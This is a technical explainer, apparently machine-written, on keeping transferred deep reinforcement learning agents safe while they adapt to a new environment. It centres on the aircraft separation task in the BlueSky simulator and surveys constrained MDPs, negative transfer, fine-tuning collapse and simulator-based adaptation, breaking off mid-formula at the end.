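# Keeping a transferred deep reinforcement learning agent safe before it has adapted to a new environment

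## Deep reinforcement learning, transfer and the aircraft separation task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to reach a goal. The environment is whatever the agent acts on. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Reinforcement learning suits problems where the goal is easy to state but the way to reach it is not. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the example of chess, where winning is easy to define.

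In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Training changes the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make actions that turned out better than average more likely. This can take many thousands of episodes, and the agent performs badly in the early ones, so developers usually train it in a simulator.

A trained agent often has to work in a target environment that differs from the source environment, where it first trained. Its policy may work poorly in the target environment until it has gained enough experience there. Mistakes during that time might only lose the agent some points in a game, but in air traffic control, driving or medicine they can injure people, and researchers have studied how to prevent them.

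### Markov decision processes, with and without constraints

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, build it from five parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

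$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\,\right]$$

Here $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are the rewards at the first three steps, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. The same expected sum, counted from a given state onwards, is the value of that state under the policy. Many algorithms train one network to estimate this value and another to pick the actions. In practice the agent rarely sees the whole state and has to act on observations, such as sensor readings.

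Reward alone is an awkward way to express safety, because enough reward can outweigh an accident. The constrained Markov decision process therefore adds a safety cost $c(s,a)$, a number kept apart from reward that records unsafe events or states. The agent must now maximise $J(\pi)$ while keeping the expected cost below a limit $d$:

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,c_1 + \gamma\, c_2 + \gamma^2 c_3 + \cdots\,\right] \le d$$

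A common way to solve this is to give the cost $c$ a weight $\lambda$ and train on the combined signal $r - \lambda c$. The algorithm raises the weight when the measured cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Because the weight rises only after the agent has broken the limit, a policy can exceed the limit for much of its training and still satisfy it at the end.

The limit is also weaker than it looks, because it applies to an average. Suppose each dangerous approach between two aircraft costs 1, there is no discounting, and the limit is 0.1 per episode. A policy that causes one such approach in every ten episodes meets the limit, as does one that causes none in 99 episodes and ten in the hundredth. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the guarantee as statistical, meaning that it does not forbid any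 single violation. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez set out stricter forms, including a cap on the probability that the total cost exceeds a threshold, and an instantaneous constraint that must hold at every step. The instantaneous constraint is closest to what people usually mean by "safe", but Kushwaha and colleagues call it challenging for learning, and engineers often enforce it with a mechanism outside the policy.

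### Transfer

Transfer learning means using what an agent gained in a source environment to do better in a target environment. The simplest method is to copy the network's weights and start from those instead of from random numbers. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates other options with HalfCheetah, a standard test in which a simulated two-legged body has to run as fast as it can. A new agent could learn from recorded runs of an expert, or plan with an existing model of the body's physics. It could also use an expert policy to identify actions that are likely to be good, or use that policy's value estimates to judge how promising a situation is.

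Transfer methods also differ in how much the agent trains in the target environment. In zero-shot transfer, the policy runs there with no further training. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter definition that also rules out any data from the target environment beforehand. A policy with a memory may still adjust its behaviour within an episode as it observes more, but its weights stay the same. Fine-tuning trains the already trained network further on experience from the target environment. Zhu and colleagues place few-shot transfer between the two, because the agent needs only a handful of interactions with the target environment.

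Deployment often combines zero-shot transfer and fine-tuning, because a policy that will later be fine-tuned must first act in the new environment without that tuning. The usual transfer metrics listed by Zhu and colleagues include the agent's initial performance in the target environment, its final performance, and the training time it needs to reach a set level. These measure returns and learning speed but do not count unsafe events separately, so an accident shows up only if the reward accounts for it.

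### What can change between source and target

Two environments can differ in any part of the Markov decision process. Kirk and colleagues classify the differences by which part changes and illustrate them with driving examples.

A change of layout or traffic alters the situations the agent meets. For example, a car that learned in one city now drives in another with different junctions. Its handling and sensors are unchanged, but its policy has to deal with arrangements it may never have met.

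A change of dynamics, meaning a change in $P$, alters what an action does. For example, the same brake pressure stops a car over a different distance on a different road surface. Research often isolates this kind of change in simulation. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) varies physical properties such as gravity and friction and keeps the reward the same.

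A change of observations alters how the world appears to the agent. For example, a camera produces different images of the same street at dusk or in rain than at noon. The right action may be the same, but the network receives inputs unlike those it trained on.

Kirk and colleagues also include a change of reward, where the goal differs. This matters less here because keeping aircraft apart means the same thing in every sector. Real transfers tend to combine several kinds of change. For example, moving from a simulator to a physical robot usually changes the starting situations, the dynamics and the observations at once.

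Researchers have studied changes in dynamics less than changes in starting state or observations. Of the 55 test environments in Kirk and colleagues' survey, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the observations and 19 the dynamics. This is mostly because rearranging objects in a simulator is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Success on these tests is therefore better evidence that an agent can handle new layouts than that it can handle new physics.

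The expected cost $J_c(\pi)$ depends on the environment as well as the policy, so a policy that stayed within its safety limit in the source environment may exceed it in the target, even if its weights have not changed.

### Keeping aircraft apart in BlueSky

Separation assurance means keeping aircraft a safe distance from one another, which human controllers do today. In *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020) asked whether the aircraft could do it themselves. Their version of the task has since served as a test of transfer.

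The setting is BlueSky, an air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology. Hoekstra and Ellerbroek (2016), in *BlueSky ATC Simulator Project*, describe it as open-source and built on open data, with models of aircraft performance, autopilots and navigation. They wanted a shared tool that would make different groups' results comparable, but this has only partly succeeded. Groot, Leto and colleagues (2024), in *BlueSky-Gym*, observe that studies of similar air traffic problems still differ in traffic density, aircraft models and the definition of the decision process, and that the code is often unavailable. Scores from different BlueSky studies should therefore not be compared without checking the scenarios.

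In Brittain and colleagues' task, aircraft enter a sector (a block of airspace) along fixed routes that cross one another. A new aircraft arrives on each route at random intervals of 3 to 6 minutes, up to a total that is normally 30. All are Airbus A320s. Each aircraft is an agent running a copy of the same network, which trains on the agents' pooled experience. Every 12 seconds, each agent chooses to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. It may not turn off its route. *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2021) ties the 12-second interval to how often radar updates an aircraft's position.

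The network's input includes the aircraft's own speed, acceleration, route and distance to the sector exit. It also covers every other aircraft that is on the same route, or on a crossing route and not yet past the intersection. For each of these, the input includes the distance between the two aircraft and how far each is from the point where their routes cross. The number of these other aircraft keeps changing, so the network contains an attention mechanism, which learns how much weight to give each one and combines their data into an input of fixed size. Brittain and colleagues assume that every agent receives the others' positions and movements, for instance from the signals that aircraft broadcast.

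A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft come closer than the permitted minimum, here 3 nautical miles (about 5.6 kilometres). The reward has two parts, $R(s,a) = R(s) + R(a)$. With $d$ as the distance in nautical miles to the closest other aircraft, they are:

$$R(s) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } d < 3 \\ -\alpha + \delta d & \text{if } 3 \le d < 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad R(a) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the agent holds speed} \\ -\psi & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

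The first line is the penalty for a loss of separation, which only the aircraft involved receive. The second line should act as a warning, with a small penalty that grows as another aircraft closes in from 10 miles to 3. Beyond 10 miles, this penalty is zero. The $\psi$ term discourages needless speed changes. Brittain and colleagues set it at 0.001, so one step inside the 3-mile limit carries the same penalty as a thousand speed changes. The formula does not reward early arrival, and the best possible return is zero.

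The published constants for the warning term, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, give a reward of +0.05 at 3 miles and almost +0.40 just short of 10, so the formula as written rewards aircraft for staying within 10 miles of each other. Guo and colleagues state that the two constants should keep the reward between −1 and 0, which requires a $\delta$ of 0.01 or less when $\alpha$ is 0.1. The most likely explanations are a misprint or a rescaling of distance in the code, but anyone who rebuilds the task from the published numbers should know about the discrepancy.

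The aircraft separation task is an ordinary Markov decision process with many agents and no separate cost function for safety. A single reward combines safety and smooth flying, using weights that the designers fixed in advance. Guo and colleagues considered but rejected the constrained form, arguing that each aircraft's constraints would depend on what the others do, and that so many linked constraints would make training intractable.

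The score is simpler than the reward and counts how many of the 30 aircraft leave the sector without conflict, where "conflict" means a loss of separation. Each loss of separation normally removes two aircraft from the score, so a score of 28 usually means there was one. The score doesn't measure severity, so an approach to 2.9 miles counts the same as a collision. In *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces*, Aziz and Wei (2026) make finer distinctions, using "conflict" for a predicted breach, "loss of separation" for an actual one, and "near mid-air collision" for an approach within 500 feet.

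Airliners are a hard case because they cannot stop. A car can wait at a junction, and the aircraft in Aziz and Wei's study can slow to zero and hover. An A320 has to keep flying within a limited range of speeds, and changing speed takes a long time to create separation. An aircraft that slows by 20 knots needs nine minutes to fall 3 nautical miles behind where it would otherwise have been. At a cruising speed of 450 knots, it covers 1.5 nautical miles between decisions, half the minimum permitted separation. The agents therefore have to settle which aircraft crosses first long before any of them reaches the intersection, and it may be too late to correct a poor choice by the time it becomes obvious. Brittain and colleagues suspect that speed changes alone cannot resolve some arrangements of traffic, and would hand those to a human controller.

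### Moving the network to another sector

Suppose a network trained in one sector is moved to a second, where the routes cross in different places. Its adaptation period runs from its first use there until full adaptation, when the policy meets the safety standard set for that sector without temporary help. Earlier training will often shorten this period. Brittain and colleagues tested this by training a network on a mixture of sectors, starting from weights it had learned in one sector. Earlier training can also make learning or behaviour in the target environment worse, which is called negative transfer.

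Two kinds of uncertainty affect the network's choices in the meantime. Model uncertainty concerns the policy's learned parameters, which may be wrong for crossings like this one because the network was trained on few of them. More data could reduce this uncertainty. State uncertainty concerns the true situation and is caused by noise in sensing or communication, such as a slight error in a position report. More training data does not remove that noise.

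An immediate safety enhancement reduces failures from the first step in the target environment, before any training there. Guo and colleagues use the term for DODA, a module they attach to a trained network. Engineers can also supervise the policy without changing it. A shield checks each proposed action and replaces those it classifies as unsafe, while a backup controller, which is simpler and trusted, takes over when the learned policy nears a safety limit. Both need to detect danger early. A safety critic, a learned function that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure later, can do this. A guide policy is a safe policy that acts in place of the learning policy, or alongside it, during adaptation.

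## How a transferred policy can act unsafely while it adapts

The harm a policy does while it adapts depends on how often it fails and how long adaptation takes. Let $f_k$ be the expected number of failures in episode $k$ in the target environment, and let $K$ be the last episode before full adaptation. The expected harm of the adaptation period is the sum

$$H = f_1 + f_2 + \cdots + f_K$$

In the aircraft task, $f_k$ is the expected number of aircraft that lose separation in episode $k$. If the policy never reaches the safety standard, the sum keeps growing. A related quantity, regret, adds up the return an agent loses compared with the best possible policy, so it includes losses from inefficiency as well as accidents, whereas $H$ counts only failures.

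### Why the usual measures can miss the harm

The usual transfer metrics (starting score, speed of learning and final score) can all look good while $H$ is large.

Suppose two networks are transferred to the same sector, which has 30 aircraft per episode, and are scored on how many aircraft keep separation. Network A scores 29 before any training there. Once training starts, its score falls to 20 for 100 episodes, returns to 29 for the next 200, and then reaches 30. Network B starts at 28 and improves steadily to 30 over 600 episodes. Network A starts with a better score, adapts in half the time and finishes at the same level. But about 1,200 aircraft lose separation under Network A while it adapts, compared with about 600 under Network B.

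A starting score can also mislead because it is usually compared with the score of an untrained agent, which is very easy to beat. When Brittain and colleagues chose aircraft speeds at random, between 10 and 18 of the 30 aircraft left the sector without conflict, depending on the layout. By comparison, a transferred network that scored 24.6 would seem to have an excellent head start, even though 5.4 aircraft per episode were losing separation.

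### A fast transfer between aircraft sectors

A 2020 transfer experiment by Brittain and colleagues produced a result that is impressive by the usual measures. They had trained their system, D2MAV-A, separately in three sectors, A, B and C, which differ in the number and direction of their routes. They then created case D, which picks one of the three layouts at random for each episode. One network started case D with the weights it had learned in C, and another started with random weights. They counted a network as converged when its average score over 150 episodes first reached the maximum of 30. The transferred network converged after 908 episodes, and the network trained from scratch converged after 37,172.

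This transfer was easy because about a third of the episodes in case D used the layout of sector C, which the network had already mastered. The count of 908 episodes excludes the earlier training in C, where D2MAV-A needed 68,912 episodes to converge, so the transferred network trained for longer overall than the one that started from scratch. The earlier training hardly matters for safety, since failures in the source simulator hurt nobody and only episodes in the target environment count towards $H$.

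The transferred network's score declined slightly at the start. Brittain and colleagues suspect the weights were adjusting to the new layouts. Their learning curve is a rolling average over 150 episodes, which would hide the depth of a short drop. If ten more aircraft lost separation in each of 15 episodes, the average would fall by only one.

The paper does not give the number of conflicts along the way, but a rough calculation shows how large it could be. Suppose that 5.4 of the 30 aircraft in each episode end in conflict at first, and that this rate falls steadily to zero over 908 episodes. The average is then 2.7 per episode, and the total is

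$$H \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times 5.4 \times 908 \approx 2{,}450$$

That is 9% of the roughly 27,000 aircraft that fly during the period. The total is an illustration and not a measurement, because the 908 and the 5.4 come from different simulated experiments, the first by Brittain and colleagues and the second by Guo and colleagues. It also depends on how the failure rate declines. The total would be about 780 if the rate halved every 100 episodes, and about 4,900 if it stayed at 5.4 until the last episode.

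Training from scratch in the target environment would still be far worse. When aircraft choose speeds at random, about 15 of 30 are lost per episode, averaged over the three layouts. If losses fell steadily from that level to zero over 37,172 episodes, about 275,000 aircraft would be lost in total. This is probably an overestimate, because learning tends to be fastest early on. Even so, transfer seems likely to remove most of the harm, but the remainder would be unacceptable in real airspace.

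Four separate causes contribute to that remainder:

- The old policy can be wrong in unfamiliar states.
- The agent can try bad actions in order to learn.
- An update can make the network temporarily worse.
- Earlier training can turn out to be a poor starting point.

If engineers freeze the weights and always use the policy's preferred action, only errors in unfamiliar states remain, but then the policy never adapts.

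### Wrong actions in unfamiliar states

Training adjusts a network's output in the states the agent visits. Its output in other states is a side effect of those adjustments and is untested. The network still produces an action in those states, usually with no sign that they are new.

Guo and colleagues trained a version of D2MAV-A in one BlueSky sector until it converged, then used it in three sectors with different routes and intersections. They report that the policy was no longer safe in any of them. These targets did not include the source sector, which may be why the result was much worse than the slight decline in case D.

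In *Protective Policy Transfer*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2020) trained simulated walking and hopping robots in one physics simulator, then moved them to another and added a delay of 8 to 50 milliseconds that was not present in training. They had randomly varied friction, mass and other properties during training, a standard way to prepare policies for such changes. Without further training, the robots stayed safe, meaning they did not fall or lose their balance, for an average of only 15%, 17% and 30% of the maximum episode length, depending on the robot.

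Safe actions were available in the new simulator, but the policy trained for the task did not take them. A second policy, which Yu and colleagues had trained mainly to keep the robot upright, lasted for 75% to 100% of the maximum length under the same conditions.

Such errors can also compound, because a wrong action may take the agent into a state even further from its training, where the next action is more likely to be wrong too. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each familiar step, and that after one mistake everything it does is wrong. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong actions is then up to about $\varepsilon T^2/2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that is 5, compared with 0.1 if the agent recovered after each mistake. *FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites this quadratic growth as a known limit of robots trained by imitation,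 and the same reasoning applies to any policy that cannot recover outside familiar states.

A transferred policy is not always this bad. In *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car in a simple motorway environment and then tested it on lane changes in medium traffic. An untrained policy crashed in 75% of episodes. The source policy crashed in only 1%, though that rate would still be far too high on a real road. The source policy was also slow and earned about two-thirds of the reward that a fully adapted policy later achieved.

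### Exploration

An agent must sometimes try unfamiliar actions to find out whether they are better than its usual ones. D2MAV-A does this by assigning a probability to each of its three speed commands and choosing among them at random according to those probabilities. Its training includes a small bonus for keeping some of that randomness, so that the network doesn't settle on fixed choices too early.

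Occasional exploration adds up over an episode. If an agent explores with probability 1% at each decision, the chance that it does so at least once in 100 decisions is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. How much an exploratory action matters depends on whether the agent can undo it. An aircraft that speeds up unnecessarily can usually slow down again 12 seconds later, but a car that moves into an occupied lane cannot undo the resulting collision.

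A safety cost does not solve the problem at the start because, as Huang and colleagues point out, the agent cannot yet reliably estimate what is dangerous. It often has to incur the cost to learn it. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with robots, which take many useless actions when they explore unfamiliar regions. Earlier methods often relied on a person to step in.

Yu and colleagues tested robots that switched between a policy trained for the task and one trained to keep them upright. The right thresholds for switching depended on the new environment, so the researchers searched for them by trial and error. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of past trials to choose the next settings to try, caused an average of 7 to 10 failed trials per robot with at most 20 trials. A more cautious search, which started with the protective policy and relaxed the thresholds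 step by step, caused at most two. The Bayesian search performed the task better on all four robots, so someone comparing only the final scores would have preferred it despite the additional failures.

Yu and colleagues did not test ordinary fine-tuning in the new environments, partly because they thought it would probably cause many unsafe trials.

### Updates that make the policy worse

Fine-tuning can damage a working policy. Most of the evidence comes from offline-to-online reinforcement learning, in which an agent first learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and then continues to train live. In many of these experiments, the task is the same in both stages, so a drop in performance at the start of live training cannot come from a change of task. Researchers look for the cause in the switch to new data and in the training updates.

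Zhang and colleagues call this drop "initial unlearning" and trace it to the agent's value estimates. Training on recorded data often keeps these estimates deliberately low so that the agent does not overrate actions that do not appear in the data. Live experience then gives returns on a different scale. Suppose a good action is worth 10, but the network estimates it at 2. The agent tries a poor action worth 5, and the network accurately corrects its estimate for that action to 5. The poor action now ranks above the good one, so the next update makes the policy worse by shifting it towards the poor action.

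Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a warm-up stage. Before full fine-tuning begins, the robot runs its existing policy in the live environment, and the value estimates are trained on a mixture of this new experience and the old recordings. Without this stage, performance in simulated tasks such as stacking and pushing cubes fell immediately, and cube-stacking took 28,000 steps to reach 80% success, compared with 18,000 for the full method.

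In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) are less convinced that a warm-up is enough. They measured the early drop separately from the final result, as the difference between the initial success rate and the lowest rate in the first 100,000 live steps. Their six tasks involved a robot arm in a kitchen, a robot hand and a four-legged robot in a maze. When they removed the old recordings from live training, success often fell sharply at the start. The main exception was a door-opening task where the policy's initial success rate was too low to fall much further. Neither longer warm-ups nor changes to the learning rate, batch size or network size reliably prevented the drop.

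The two results may be compatible, because Zhang and colleagues kept the old recordings and used them in both the warm-up and the later training, whereas Cho and colleagues studied agents that no longer had such recordings. This difference matters for transfer because an operator who receives a trained network may not receive its training data.

It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from the value estimates. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes failures to diverging value estimates and rapidly growing errors on the original data. Starting again with a new value network does not easily solve the problem, since *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a new one often disrupts the policy early on, before the network has learned enough. However, Cho and colleagues found that the collapse still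 happened when they slowed the shift in value estimates by penalising changes to the value network. They had more success when they kept the policy itself close to its pretrained version at first.

Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, found another source of damage on the policy side. Some methods keep training part of the agent to imitate whatever data it has. This preserves the original behaviour while the old data is available. Once that data is gone, the agent imitates its own recent, narrow experience, which quickly erases what it had learned. Its actions become less varied, so later experience is narrower still. Performance improved substantially when the researchers stopped the imitation and froze the pretrained part.

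*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured how long these drops lasted in 24 runs with simulated robots, half of them on tasks with altered physics and rewards. The median run took 12,000 live steps to return to its original score, and the slowest took 38,000. A run that has recovered may still be unsafe, because its original score may itself be below the safety standard. For all three methods tested, the drop was larger on average when the task had changed. The paper's proposed method, HiP3, had strong final scores, but its developers still recommend safeguards during early fine-tuning, such as keeping the old policy as a fallback.

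A good final score can hide an early drop in performance. In one run in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), a simulated hopping robot got drastically worse at the start of fine-tuning, then recovered, and after a million steps was better than when it began. Cho and colleagues found the same problem when they compared existing methods. WSRL and PORL were more prone to large early drops than the more conservative Cal-QL, but finished with average success rates of 84% and 79%, compared with 69% for Cal-QL.

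These studies measure task success or return, not accidents, and a robot arm that fails to open a microwave usually harms nobody. Cho and colleagues did not test their method under strict safety limits, but they warn that such a collapse could lead to harmful decisions in medicine or robotics. In the aircraft task, the score is directly tied to safety because it counts aircraft that avoid conflict.

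The decline in Brittain and colleagues' transfer was small by comparison. Their training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, may be part of the reason, because it discourages any update from changing the probability of an action by more than about 20%. However, their system updated the network after every 30 episodes, so after a bad update the network would have guided about 900 aircraft before the next correction.

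### Negative transfer

Earlier training can also make an agent perform worse than one trained from scratch. A network might learn in one sector that slowing an aircraft down nearly always resolves a conflict at a crossing. In a sector with closely spaced traffic on each route, slowing down could bring the aircraft behind too close. The network would have to unlearn the habit, which would raise the failure rate and lengthen adaptation.

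The HiP3 experiments give a fairly clear case in which the pretraining that worked better in the source environment was worse preparation for a new one. They compared "optimistic" pretrained policies, which pursued high predicted reward, with "pessimistic" ones, which stayed where the agent's model of the environment was reliable. Each was then fine-tuned for 100,000 steps. The pessimistic policies did better on the original tasks, with an average score of 86 against 57, but worse on altered tasks, with 34 against 68.

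Negative transfer, in the strict sense, means that a policy does worse than one with no earlier training. In the same paper, MBPO, an algorithm that learns only from live experience, scored 47 on an altered running task and 86 on an altered hopping task. Three of the four pessimistic policies scored lower than MBPO on the same task, with scores of 13 in running and 32 and 38 in hopping. The comparison is rough, since the algorithms differ and MBPO's running scores varied widely, but the gaps in hopping are large.

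Caution during pretraining helps keep an agent safe when the environment stays the same. If the environment changes, a policy that avoids everything unfamiliar may learn too slowly to become safe, while one that explores more adapts better but takes more risks as it learns.

Huang and colleagues' lane-changing results are more mixed. They fine-tuned the source policy directly in the new traffic and compared it with agents that trained there from scratch under a safety constraint. Their safety cost rises when the car leaves a gap of less than 1.2 seconds to another vehicle. These are the results after training, in medium traffic:

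| Training method | Average safety cost | Episodes with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned source policy | 0.84 | 3% |
| PPO-Lag, from scratch | 0.68 | 5% |
| SAC-Lag, from scratch | 1.69 | 8% |

The fine-tuned car kept less distance from other vehicles than the PPO-Lag car did, but it crashed less often. It did better than the SAC-Lag car on both measures, and SAC-Lag is arguably the fairer comparison because the source policy came from the same family of algorithms. The results therefore do not show that transfer made driving less safe overall.

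Negative transfer is also hard to detect in safety-critical tasks. Proving it requires comparing the transferred agent with one that learns the target task from scratch, and nobody would allow an agent to do that with real aircraft or patients. Developers have to look for negative transfer in simulation instead, but the simulator may lack the differences between the source and target environments that cause it.

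## The argument for immediate safety enhancement, and the objections

The claim that a transferred policy needs protection from its first step comes from the conclusion of Guo and colleagues' 2021 paper. They expected their module, DODA, to be useful wherever a deep reinforcement learning (DRL) agent has to adapt to a new environment, because it would provide "immediate safety enhancement before the DRL agent fully adapts". They did not test this directly. The agent's network weights stayed frozen in all of their experiments, so the results only cover policies that were not adapting. Further training could change the network in ways that make the module less effective.

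The paper makes the claim in one sentence, but a full argument for it needs five premises:

1. The transferred policy is unsafe in the target environment.
2. Adapting it takes experience from that environment.
3. Failures during adaptation count as much as later ones.
4. Some measure reduces those failures from the first step.
5. The measure costs less than the harm it prevents.

If all five are true, developers should use the measure as soon as the policy starts running. Most of the objections are that developers should do something else.

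### Training on varied environments

The network that Guo and colleagues found unsafe had trained only in the simplest of their four sectors. In the other three, it lost an average of 5.4, 4.3 and 6.5 of the 30 aircraft per episode. Perhaps the training was too narrow, and a network trained on many different sectors may need no adaptation in a new one. Kirk and colleagues survey research that pursues this aim by trying to stop policies from overfitting, or learning the peculiarities of their training environments.

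Aziz and Wei tried this in BlueSky. In their training environment, two routes ran through a circular sector with a radius of about 30 nautical miles. The routes' endpoints changed at random, so the routes could cross at any angle. The number of aircraft, from 1 to 20, also varied, as did their spacing and preferred speeds. Every second, each aircraft could slow down by 5 knots, hold its speed or speed up by 5 knots. Training covered about 75 days of simulated traffic.

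Aziz and Wei also changed the network's input so that it describes other aircraft only by their distance, direction and speed relative to the agent's own aircraft. A crossing therefore produces the same input wherever it is in the sector and whichever way it is rotated. The network is a transformer, which stacks layers built around the attention mechanism. They trained versions with one, two and three layers and compared them with an attention-only network like the one in D2MAV-A.

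They tested the networks in three layouts not used in training. In the first, three routes merged at a point. The second added a four-way intersection after the merge. The third represented airspace without fixed routes, and gave each route random endpoints and a random waypoint between them. The table gives the average number of near mid-air collisions per episode, followed by the time in lost separation, summed over all pairs of aircraft. The averages cover 1,000 episodes.

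| Network | Merge | Merge and intersection | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 0.001; 30 s | 0.000; 97 s | 0.003; 1,569 s |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.001; 273 s | 0.000; 462 s | 0.000; 2,002 s |
| Three-layer transformer | 0.025; 713 s | 0.073; 599 s | 0.009; 1,654 s |
| Attention only | 0.005; 225 s | 0.010; 556 s | 0.012; 1,486 s |

The one-layer network almost eliminated near mid-air collisions in unfamiliar sectors, which is strong evidence that a change of layout need not make a policy dangerous. But aircraft still lost separation. On random routes, they did so for a total of 1,569 seconds per episode, equivalent to about five pairs spending five minutes each too close together. The attention-only network did slightly better on this measure but had four times as many near mid-air collisions.

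The move to a new layout is probably only one cause of the lost separation, since the one-layer network also averaged 1,016 seconds of it in its own training environment. Aziz and Wei suspect that speed changes alone are too limited for some of the random layouts. If so, further training in the target environment would not solve the problem either.

Their aircraft could also hover, which made their task easier than an airliner's. On random routes, an aircraft that had lost separation could leave the simulation early if it could slow to a stop. Every agent received exact information about the others. The separation limit was stricter, at 5 nautical miles instead of 3, so the times in the table are not comparable with Guo and colleagues' scores. A count of zero in 1,000 episodes is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 1,000, which would be far too high for passenger flights.

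More generally, varied training only prepares a policy for changes like those its developers thought to include. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes a policy that keeps small drones apart. The policy has almost no near mid-air collisions when satellite navigation gives accurate positions, but its developers still added a separate safety filter for when the signal is poor.

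Varied training has also fallen short on real machines. In *SPiDR* (2025), As, Qu and colleagues trained policies for a remote-controlled racing car and a four-legged robot in simulators with randomly varied physics. The policies met their safety limit in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines.

The researchers then changed the safety cost. At each training step, several copies of the simulator with different physical settings predicted the next state, and the variance of their predictions, $v(s,a)$, measured how much they disagreed. The policy trained on the cost

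$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda\, v(s,a)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This taught it to avoid situations in which the simulators disagreed. Both machines then stayed within the limit from first contact, over five trials with the car and ten with the robot. The robot never fell, whereas a policy trained with RAMU, an earlier method for safe learning under uncertainty, completed only about 12% of its trials.

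These results show that a transferred policy can sometimes be safe without adapting. But they don't count against early protection itself, because the penalty that the developers applied before the transfer reduced failures from the first step, which makes it an immediate safety enhancement too.

### Adapting in a simulator first

Perhaps a policy can get the experience it needs to adapt from simulation. Developers who know where the policy will be deployed could simulate that environment and fine-tune the policy there, where failures hurt nobody. Air traffic is a good candidate because the sector's routes are known in advance.

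The amount of experience that training requires is another reason to use simulation. Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2023), in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, trained an extended version of D2MAV-A on 256 million steps of four seconds each, equivalent to about 32 years of flying by one aircraft. Fine-tuning should need much less, but even a small fraction of this would be a long time to train with passengers on board.

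Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has built a simulator for this kind of work. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a digital twin, a detailed simulation based on data from the real system. It covers the airspace managed by the London Area Control Centre and draws on records of more than 20 million flights. It can run at up to 200 times real speed, so an agent can experience 1,000 hours of traffic in five hours.

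Pepper and colleagues made the twin unpredictable because agents that train on noise-free trajectories tend to learn those particular trajectories and can then perform poorly with real traffic. In the twin, agents receive a wind forecast but not the true wind, simulated pilots take time to respond, and climb rates vary as they do in past flights. The researchers leave radio failures and unauthorised aircraft to future work.

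It is hard to show that a simulator is accurate enough. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out the evidence they would need for the Bluebird twin in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, including how often the twin's predictions should contain an aircraft's true path. They do not yet claim that the twin meets the standard for its intended use.

Two mathematical results show how a simulator's errors affect safety. As and colleagues prove that

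$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi) \le C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\, D$$

where $C_{\text{real}}$ and $C_{\text{sim}}$ are the policy's expected safety costs in reality and, on average, in the simulators. $D$ is the average mismatch between simulated and real next states, and $L$ measures how sharply the expected future cost changes from one state to a nearby one. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the fraction $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 99, so even a small mismatch can use up the whole safety margin.

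Nobody knows $D$ without data from the real system, so the SPiDR penalty uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute. This works best when reality is close to at least some of the simulators. If every simulator leaves out the same effect, their predictions may all agree and still be wrong. However, in a simulated racing task where the training simulator lacked some of the relevant physics, SPiDR was the only method tested that stayed within the limit.

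Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, studied a more specific mismatch. They trained a policy to fly a simulated drone in a simplified model, where the drone instantly takes whatever tilt the policy commands. In the full model, a separate controller has to turn the drone to that angle, which takes time. They prove that the probability of staying safe for a whole flight in the full model is at least

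$$1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0 + \beta D)$$

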